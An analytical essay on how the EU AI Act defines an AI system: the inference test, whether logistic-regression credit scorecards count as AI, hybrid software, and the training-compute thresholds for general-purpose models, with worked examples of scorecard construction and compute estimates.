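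The disagreement is harmless for chess programs, because there is little demand to regulate them. It matters more for software that uses heuristic search to assign pupils to schools, because admission to education is on the high-risk list. A provider could cite one paragraph of the guidelines to argue that such software is AI and another to argue that it isn't.

### A capability test inside the definition

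Simple prediction systems raise a different problem. Most of the Commission's examples use averages, and few people would call them AI. One program forecasts a share price by always giving the historical average, and another uses last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow. A third uses the mean time in past cases to estimate how long a customer will wait for support.

The European Commission's rule in paragraph 49 is broader than the examples. It excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission accepts that such systems may technically rely on machine learning but says they fall outside the definition "due to" their performance. This adds a capability test to an architecture-based definition. Knowing how developers built a system is no longer enough, and an official also has to find out how well it works and whether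 something much simpler would work as well.

Suppose a company trains a large neural network to predict how long job applicants would stay with an employer, and its predictions are no more accurate than guessing the average for past employees every time. Read literally, paragraph 49 puts the network outside the AI Act. But the network still gives each applicant a different score, and an employer could reject people because of their scores. Schuett objected that some definitions of AI exclude systems that are dangerous because they fail, and paragraph 49 has the same defect. If the company later improved the network with better data, the network would then count as an AI system, even though its design hadn't changed.

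The test is also hard to apply. The Commission doesn't say which statistical rules are "basic", which measure of performance to use, or how close the simple rule has to come. A model could beat an average on one dataset but not another. A more generous reading would limit paragraph 49 to software as simple as the examples. That would make it an architecture test again and remove most of these difficulties, but the Commission would have to drop its references to performance.

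Other paragraphs mix the two kinds of definition. The Commission says in paragraph 19 that autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, "rather than a choice of a specific technique", and in paragraph 61 that classification should depend on "the specific architecture and functionality of a given system". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about one element and the second is about the whole definition. But a provider who looked only at technique, or only at behaviour, would follow only part of the guidance. The Commission adds that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. This makes the definition more flexible but harder to use, and practicability was one of Schuett's requirements.

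### Definitions without an inference test

Several widely used definitions omit the word "infers". ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international terminology standard, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. China's national terminology standard of the same year, GB/T 41867, uses almost the same definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined the ISO wording with the OECD's 2019 definition in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*. Taken literally, all three definitions could cover the payroll program.

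ISO/IEC 22989 separately defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. A note adds that in AI a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. The European Commission says its own understanding "does not contradict" this, though ISO's sense is much wider. It covers a program that applies a pay rule to hours worked, because the program derives a conclusion from a rule and a fact.

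Such breadth does little harm in a document that companies use voluntarily to agree on vocabulary or manage their own risks. The OECD makes a similar point about its definition, which it intends to cover both simple and complex systems. It sees "no clear red line but a continuum" between AI and other software, and says that anyone applying the definition in a particular context may need further criteria to narrow it. The AI Act needs a clear boundary because people applying it must decide whether a provider has duties under it.

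### How judges and practitioners cope

National courts have started to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the AI Act, but the first cases are mostly not about Article 3(1). In November 2024 a court in Sofia sent 17 questions from a case in which a mobile phone company was suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer argued that the way the company automatically calculated fees fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

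That right applies only if a high-risk AI system played a part in the decision. The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) mention algorithms, source code and "black box data", but none is directly about whether the billing software is an AI system. If the software only multiplies usage by a tariff, it is basic data processing in the Commission's terms, and the customer cannot rely on Article 86.

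The same Sofia court later asked about software that an expert witness had used in a dispute between two insurers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and reproduces the questions, the first of which is whether the high-risk category includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". This wording treats automation and AI as interchangeable, although Article 3(1) is meant to distinguish them. In what appears to be the same case, MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. A simulation that only applies equations of motion written by people would probably fail the inference test, however complicated the equations. EU Law Radar's commentary focuses on function, particularly on whether an expert's software assists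 a judge.

Companies have to decide for themselves whether a system meets the definition. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how employees of one industrial company with more than 100,000 staff classify AI systems under the Act. They built an online tool that turns the Act's rules into questions. One question summarizes Article 3(1) by asking whether the system generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy, and "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules".

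In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. The systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions, software that looks for fights in train surveillance video, and a program that infers the state of a power grid from substation measurements. In the second phase, 67 other people used the tool alone, and the researchers analysed their clicks and questionnaire answers.

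Users in the first phase often had trouble telling whether their system met the definition. Ten of the 11 users answered a follow-up survey, and only half of those who gave an opinion felt confident using the tool without help. In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, so the definition in Article 3(1) was probably not the main obstacle for this group.

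The study is better evidence that people were confused than that they classified systems wrongly, because Schnitzer and colleagues focused on how people used the tool instead of scoring their answers against a key. They did see some employees misread terms and misclassify systems as a result. The participants also chose or volunteered AI projects to classify, so few would have brought ordinary software such as a payroll program, for which the definition is most needed.

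The researchers collected their data before the Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025. They think the guidelines help but criticise the Commission for leaving "limited capacity" undefined. Their results suggest that more examples would be useful, since users of the tool opened definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help. References to the text of the Act were the least effective.

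### Defining AI by its components

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that improving the wording of Article 3(1) would not be enough. They call it a "conceptual" definition, meaning that it sets the scope of a law without showing regulators what to look at. They compare AI systems to an octopus, which can change its colour and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs, and want regulators to concentrate on the parts of an AI system that are just as permanent.

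They identify three such parts from a review of more than twenty policy documents, five interviews and their own experience. The first is the decision model, which turns data into predictions and then applies a rule to them. In a radiology tool, for example, the model estimates the probability of disease and a threshold determines which areas to flag. The second is the data, including data the system collects while in use. The third is the interface people use to interact with the system. Each part has three issues for regulators to examine, such as biased training data, the privacy of users' data, and the protection of children.

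Tomić and Štimac then compare the nine issues with the Act and find gaps in its treatment of all of them. For instance, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, but Tomić and Štimac say it has no explicit provision for assessing the bias of a complex model after training.

Their framework is useful for inspecting a system that a law already covers. It draws attention to thresholds and other hand-written decision rules, which can harm people as much as the learned model can. But it doesn't establish which systems count as AI. The payroll program also has decision rules, data and an interface, and lacks only a statistical model. Requiring that model would exclude expert systems from the definition, while making it optional would let in almost all software. Tomić and Štimac describe the Act's definition as covering anything that autonomously processes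 data to produce outputs, which is true only if the word "infers" adds no further requirement. They present their framework as a complement to the Act's risk categories, so regulators would still need something like Article 3(1) to decide which products to inspect.

### The test cases

The rules engine most likely falls outside the AI Act. Programmers wrote every rule and the order in which the software applies them, so it matches both the exclusion in recital 12 and the Commission's description of basic data processing. If so, someone wrongly refused a benefit gets no protection from the Act's high-risk duties, even though benefit eligibility is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the agency rebuilt the engine as an expert system, with the legislation in a knowledge base and an inference engine to apply it, the software could become AI under the Act while still paying each claimant the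 same amount as before. The scorecard is harder to classify because its points were learned from data, but with logistic regression.

The hiring pipeline is an AI system. Its language model learned from data, and the fixed code that sends out invitations doesn't exempt it, because recital 12 excludes only systems that run on rules defined "solely" by people. The European Commission says that a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically, as this code does. Ranking job applicants is on the high-risk list, so the pipeline passes both of the Act's filters.

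The small-model agent is also an AI system, regardless of its size, because distillation is a form of machine learning. The ordinary code that runs the agent's tools does not change this. The inference test can classify the agent as soon as it exists, whereas a function test can classify it only after someone gives it a task. But Article 3(1) does not distinguish a spam filter from an agent that can break into a company's servers, since both pass the inference test.

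## Hybrid software: how much learning makes a system AI

A credit scorecard is simple hybrid software. The lender's staff usually decide which facts about an applicant to count, and logistic regression sets only the points for each fact. Banks, insurers and regulators disagree about whether that is enough learning to make a scorecard an AI system. If it is, lenders will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

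### The dispute over logistic regression

The financial industry started lobbying before the EU adopted the AI Act. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) argued that regression and other simple techniques needed regulating only when firms combined them with machine learning in hybrid systems. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the European Commission at first told national governments it considered regression to be AI. Two months later, the Commission published guidelines on the definition that excluded logistic regression at the banks' request, according to *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

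It is unclear whether the European Commission's guidelines exclude linear and logistic regression from the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Under paragraph 42, systems fall outside the definition if they "improve mathematical optimisation" or "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exempt regression itself, or only software that speeds it up. The Commission explains that "those models have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of use can be a sign of this. But according to recital 12 of the Act, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". On that wording, any system that can infer has already gone beyond it.

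The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that software that scores people stays within the definition even if it uses logistic regression. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts changes that make a system more efficient with "adjustments of their decision making models". Deciding who is eligible for a benefit involves adjusting a decision-making model, so in the ICCL's view the exemption doesn't apply. The ICCL also calls the Commission's reasoning about long use "bizarre", because a method's age has nothing to do with whether it infers.

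The ICCL's conclusion is stronger than its argument from paragraph 45. That paragraph concerns systems that adjust themselves, whereas a typical scorecard keeps the same points until someone recalculates them. A better argument is that the Commission's examples all involve machine learning that helps with some other calculation, which a scorecard does not do. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, add that training any machine learning model is an optimisation problem, since the algorithm looks for the parameters that minimise error. If that were enough to exempt regression, it would exempt neural networks too.

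The industry doubts that its exemption is safe. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (April 2026), written on behalf of banks and insurers, warned of signs that the EU's AI Office was reconsidering it. Bank supervisors were also unsure. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues wrote in *AI's impact on banking* (2025) that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

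The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) tries to settle the question from the wording of Article 3(1). It concludes that generalised linear models, the family of formulas that includes linear and logistic regression, lack autonomy, adaptiveness and the capacity to infer. Experts specify the equation, it stays the same while in use, and anyone can trace how each input affects the result.

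These are weak arguments about the Act's definition. Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional and doesn't mention traceability. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks they studied let AI models keep learning after deployment, so a test of adaptiveness would exempt those banks' neural networks as well. Experts also don't specify the whole equation. In the German Association of Actuaries' own example, a formula for motor insurance claims, the logarithm of a driver's expected claims falls by 0.025 with each year of age. Actuaries decide that age belongs in the formula, but in practice they would estimate the 0.025 from data.

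The industry's policy argument is stronger. The actuaries argue that insurers have less reason to choose transparent models if these carry the same duties as opaque ones. The European Central Bank (2026) argues similarly for banks, whose supervisors already examine these models. It wants to exempt generalised linear models from the high-risk rules for credit scoring, except where they form part of a more complex AI system. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has proposed an exemption for life and health insurance models under human supervision. The question was still open in July 2026, when EIOPA sent the Commission its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

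The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, opposes such exemptions because regression can seriously affect people's access to credit, insurance and welfare, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. Transparency only partly answers this objection, because it makes a biased scorecard easier to correct but someone still has to look for the bias. The central bank and EIOPA at least propose to change only the high-risk category, not the definition of AI, so regression could still count as AI under the Act's bans.

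The German Banking Industry Committee wants to exempt "stand-alone" regression, but accepts that a system containing regression may be AI if other components "materially shape" its decisions, for example by generating the facts that the regression uses. Lenders therefore need a way to tell how much of a scorecard comes from the data.

### Levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven offer a scale that grades systems by how far data, rather than people, determine the way inputs lead to outputs.

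| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Fixed mapping | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1: Parametric adaptation | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2: Structural selection | Which of several ready-made options to use | Stepwise selection, which adds the most useful variables one at a time |
| 3a: Explicit construction | A new structure that people can read | A decision tree |
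| 3b: Implicit construction | A structure without written rules | Nearest-neighbour methods, which judge a case by the most similar past cases |
| 4: Representational construction | The features that describe each case | Deep neural networks, including language models |

Logistic regression is at Level 1 because people fix its form in advance:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

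Each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is the weight of that fact, and b is a constant. The formula turns any value of z into a probability between 0 and 1. If z is 0, the probability is 50 per cent, and if z is −3, it is about 5 per cent. Training changes only b and the weights, so it cannot add a new kind of rule, such as one that takes income into account only for people who have missed payments.

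Scorecards usually sort facts such as income into ranges, called bins, and give each bin its own points. If an algorithm chooses the bins, the system can reach Level 3a. A common method uses entropy, which measures how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the group with a given outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if everyone in the group repaid and 1 if half defaulted. The algorithm tries different places to split the group in two. It picks the split with the largest information gain, which is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their size.

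Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.47. Twenty of the 100 had paid a bill late, and 8 of those 20 defaulted, compared with 2 of the other 80. Splitting the borrowers by late payment reduces the average entropy to 0.33, a gain of 0.14. If no other split reduces it more, the algorithm makes this one and then looks for further splits within each group. It stops when it reaches a limit that people set, such as a minimum group size.

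The boundary between Levels 2 and 3a is a matter of degree, as Poretschkin and Naeven acknowledge. If an algorithm may split a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers, there are 99 places for a single split. People could list them all beforehand, so this is closer to choosing from preset options. With eight splits, there are about 171 billion combinations, and the data effectively determine the result.

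### Two scorecards from the same records

To see how much these differences matter, Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. They built the scorecards on 70 per cent of the records and tested them on the rest. For ethical reasons, they left out each borrower's age and number of dependents.

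For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm chose the bins by entropy. Another algorithm then added variables one at a time, picking whichever improved the predictions most, until the improvement became too small. For the manual scorecard, Poretschkin and Naeven chose the bins and variables themselves, as a bank's analysts might. They started with bins of equal size, looked at the default rate in each, and adjusted the boundaries. They kept variables that separated good borrowers from bad ones well enough on a standard measure.

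Both methods required every bin to contain at least 5 per cent of the borrowers and, with a few exceptions, required the risk to rise or fall steadily from one bin to the next. Both scorecards replaced each bin with its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the bin's share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all defaulters. Logistic regression then set the weights, and a final step converted them into points so that 20 extra points doubled the odds that a borrower would not default.

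| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the bins and variables | Algorithms | People |
| Level of inference | 3a | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Bins for known monthly income | 8 | 5 |
| Points for one payment 30 to 59 days late | −13 | −14 |
| Points for using 55 per cent of available credit | −12 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Both scorecards rank about 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

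When defaults are rare, as they are here at about 6.7 per cent of borrowers, a model can have a high AUROC and still be poor at finding defaulters. Average precision is more sensitive to this problem. It summarises precision (the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted) across all levels of recall (the share of future defaulters who are rejected). As a lender rejects more applicants, starting with the riskiest, recall rises but precision usually falls. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.067, and both scorecards do far better.

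The semi-automated scorecard scores slightly higher on both measures. Its lead in average precision is larger, perhaps because the algorithm used that measure to select variables. But Poretschkin and Naeven tested one split of one dataset and give no margin of error, so the lead may be partly luck. A lender would have little reason to prefer either scorecard for its accuracy.

Individual borrowers might still care which scorecard the lender uses. The two share five of their six variables and score late payments almost identically, but someone using 55 per cent of their available credit loses 12 points on the semi-automated scorecard and none on the manual one. If nothing else differed, those 12 points would cut the estimated odds of repayment by about a third. Differences in the bins make the semi-automated scorecard harsher in some cases and more lenient in others.

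The two scorecards could have different legal status. Poretschkin and Naeven think that Levels 3 and 4 have the capacity to infer, Level 0 does not, and Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. If paragraph 42 exempts regression, the manual scorecard may fall outside the AI Act while the semi-automated one falls within it. Poretschkin and Naeven also mention a reading in which fitting the weights to data already counts as deriving a model from data, which would make both scorecards AI. In either case, they think regulators must examine the whole process of building a scorecard. The final step is logistic regression for both scorecards, so anyone who looked only at that step would misclassify the semi-automated one.

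Under their classification, a scorecard stays at Level 3a if an analyst merges two similar bins that the algorithm made, because most of the structure still comes from the data. If the analyst discards all the algorithm's bins and draws new ones, the binning no longer counts as inference.

This distinction is not sharp, because data shaped both scorecards. Poretschkin and Naeven drew the manual bins after studying default rates in the same records. The scorecards differ in whether people or an algorithm interpreted the data. That may be the right place for a legal line, since recital 12 excludes rules that people define. But an inspector could not tell from the finished scorecard alone which side of the line it was on, and would need records of how the lender built it.

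### When only part of a system learns

The semi-automated scorecard combines ordinary formulas with a Level 3a step for choosing bins and a Level 2 step for selecting variables. Poretschkin and Naeven place the whole scorecard at Level 3a, under the rule that a system takes the level of its highest-level component. They introduce the rule only in passing, and it works better for some kinds of hybrid software than for others.

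It works well when people put limits on a learned model. The semi-automated scorecard had to follow hand-written rules about the size and order of its bins, but the algorithm still chose the boundaries. A lender might use a neural network to score applicants and a fixed rule to reject anyone under 18. The network decides the result for every adult, so it makes sense to treat the system as Level 4. This remains true even if fixed rules settle 99 cases in 100 and leave one to the network, because that applicant's loan depends entirely on what the network learned.

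The highest-component rule can rate a system too high when a learned component supplies information to fixed rules. If a benefits agency adds a neural network to its rules engine to read handwritten forms, the system jumps from Level 0 to Level 4, although the conditions for receiving the benefit have not changed. The German Banking Industry Committee would probably exempt this system, because it thinks components that only do supporting or preparatory work should not count.

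However, a claimant could lose money if the network misreads a 1 as a 7, so there is a case for calling the system AI. The Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks can deal with such cases without stretching the definition. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also leave some room to separate "strictly procedural or preparatory functions" from the rest of a system, especially if those functions run independently.

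The highest-component rule conflicts most directly with the Commission's guidelines over scientific simulations. Weather forecasters use equations from physics to simulate the atmosphere, but some processes, such as turbulence and the behaviour of clouds, take a long time to calculate. Machine learning models can approximate these processes much faster. If the model is a neural network, the highest-component rule puts the whole simulation at Level 4, but the Commission says in paragraph 43 that the simulation is not an AI system. Its reason, given in paragraph 45, is that any automatic adjustments only improve the system's computing performance.

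The idea behind this is sensible, because when a network accurately imitates equations that people have already written, learning from data speeds up the forecast without changing it. A network trained on past weather to replace the whole simulation would be different, because it would have learned its own method of predicting the weather.

But the Commission's other examples go beyond imitation. Paragraph 43 also exempts physics-based systems in which machine learning estimates parameters for established models. These systems feed learned estimates into fixed formulas, the same basic design as a hand-written affordability rule that uses a network's estimate of an applicant's future income. In paragraph 44, machine learning predicts how much traffic a satellite network will carry and helps allocate power and bandwidth. These predictions come from patterns of use, since no equation of physics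 predicts when people will make phone calls. The Commission stresses that the system performs about as well as established methods, but this reason for exempting it has the same defects as the performance test in paragraph 49.

A more consistent test would be whether patterns learned from data can change the outcome, apart from small approximation errors. This would exempt the network that imitates cloud equations but not the one that estimates an applicant's income. The satellite system would also count as AI, contrary to paragraph 44, though that would not necessarily create any duties for it.

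### What the levels leave out

Poretschkin and Naeven limit their scale to systems that learn from data. An expert system doesn't learn, so it would be at Level 0 with a payroll program, even though the Commission counts some expert systems as AI. The German Banking Industry Committee also disagrees with the Commission. It lists "classical expert systems" used in health insurance as software that is not AI, on the grounds that they always apply the same predefined rules.

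The levels also sort systems by method, so they are a poor guide to how powerful or dangerous a system is. A neural network with a dozen parameters is at Level 4, while a regression with thousands of variables is at Level 1. Poretschkin and Naeven considered using the VC dimension, a mathematical measure of how many different patterns a model could fit, but decided it was too hard to calculate in practice.

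Most importantly, the scale cannot show where the legal threshold lies. It helps officials treat similar systems alike once they have chosen one, but whether that threshold should be Level 1, 2 or 3 depends on how the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act.

### Is the scorecard AI?

If an algorithm chose the scorecard's bins, the scorecard is an AI system at Level 3a. Even the industry's exemption for stand-alone regression would be hard to apply, because the algorithm affected the decision before the regression began.

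If people chose the bins and the variables, the scorecard is a borderline case, but the text of the Act favours treating it as AI. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone define, but a regression set this scorecard's points. The recital also describes inference as deriving models from data, and fitting the weights does this. The main argument against treating the scorecard as AI rests on paragraph 42, which is ambiguous and not binding. A lender that relies on that paragraph risks the Court of Justice reading the exemption differently from the banks.

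## Definitions by training compute

The inference test puts a spam filter in the same legal category as the most advanced language model. A compute test separates them by the amount of arithmetic used in training. Lawmakers use it to pick out the few models that might be dangerous enough to need extra rules, and rarely to decide what counts as AI.

The thresholds in current laws and guidelines range from 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10^26 FLOP, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

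### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do, which is harder to measure and unknown until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites data on 231 language models. Models trained with more computation were generally better at predicting the next fragment of text. The computation used in the largest training runs also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, as language models became much more capable.

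Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure. A developer has to reserve chips and money before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, whereas it can test a model's abilities only after training. Outsiders can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the running time, without seeing the developer's code or data. And because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts most small firms.

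Compute is less closely linked to a system's abilities than to how well it predicts text. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps to predict average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator may care much more about one ability, such as finding security flaws in software, than about the average.

### Estimating the number

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of them, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

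C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more operations per parameter.

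A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A student model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, needs:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out some operations, especially those that depend on the length of the text. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N includes only those.

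The other method estimates compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

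Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets developers choose either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used more than 10^25, so the choice of method may decide borderline cases.

### What each threshold triggers

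| Threshold | Where it applies | What it triggers | Can a developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates text, speech, images or video | EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes, it is only an indicator |
| More than a third of the original model's training compute, spent on modifying it | EU | A provider's duties, limited to the modification | Yes, it is only an indicator |
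| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity | Yes, with evidence |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | Duties such as safety frameworks and incident reports, with a revenue gate | No, the number is part of the definition |

The Commission uses the 10^23 FLOP threshold to recognise general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is based on capability, but the Commission decided that it could not list all the tasks a model would have to perform. It therefore looked at eight models with roughly a billion parameters and found that all but one had taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The exception was the largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters. A model with 600 million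 parameters was above the threshold because its developer had trained it on eleven times as many tokens as the largest model.

Capability still determines whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose because it can do a wide range of things well.

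Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

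A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for instance with test results showing that its model is well behind the most capable models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safety measures have made the model harmless, because the Commission treats such measures as a way of managing the risk, not as a reason to exempt the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold because of its abilities or impact.

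California's frontier AI statute, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. All developers of such models have some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also combine the 10^26 threshold with a revenue threshold. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028.

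The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is unrelated to what a model can do, so these laws partly regulate the firm rather than the model. Two firms could train identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and have different duties because one has more revenue.

### The one-third rule

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission counts such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

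For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training on another 5 trillion tokens. Few companies that adapt a model use that much compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

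The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same extra training takes more computation on a larger model. This is fair to developers of different sizes, but it assumes that a model's abilities change roughly in proportion to the computation, which isn't true of recent training methods.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train its model R1-Zero to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The extra training took about a fifth of the compute used to train the underlying model. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's model, that training would have fallen below the one-third threshold, despite an obvious change in what the model could do.

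Under the guidelines, such a company could still count as a provider, because the one-third figure is only "indicative". But in its published FAQ, the European Commission describes the figure more like a fixed rule, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. A company reading the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it had no duties.

### Is 10^25 out of date?

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed. A training run using the whole cluster at that rate would reach the EU's systemic risk threshold in about three days and the American threshold in about a month. The first cluster of that size opened in 2024.

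The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is growing fast, though nobody knows how fast. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models to about 2,000. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross that threshold within months.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best if it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators have time to examine each one properly. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany also want a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies.

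There is also an argument for lowering the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is more capable than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability therefore has to fall over time, although one meant to cover only the leading models has to rise.

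The wording of the AI Act favours the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. As the frontier moves, more models will be above 10^25 FLOP without being among the most advanced, and their developers will have good grounds for rebutting the presumption that they have high-impact capabilities. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 would then create a lot of paperwork, but the Act would not necessarily regulate the wrong models.

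The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

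### What the number misses

Raising or lowering a compute threshold does not help if training compute is a poor guide to capability. In February 2025, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos argued in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that several common techniques could keep a model under a threshold without making it less capable. They discussed fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs.

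Epoch AI made a broader version of this argument later that year, with writers from Google DeepMind, which these rules regulate. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining (learning to predict text) accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI argues that the total has been becoming a less reliable guide as developers use other methods.

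Reasoning training is the clearest example. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Both estimates are informed guesses, since OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the improvement also came from letting o1 use more compute to answer each question.

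At the time, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The law counts this training, so its growth also raises developers' compute totals, which partly corrects the problem. But a threshold set for models that learned mostly by predicting text would still be too high for a model that learned mostly through reasoning training, if each operation of reasoning training adds more ability than an operation spent on predicting text.

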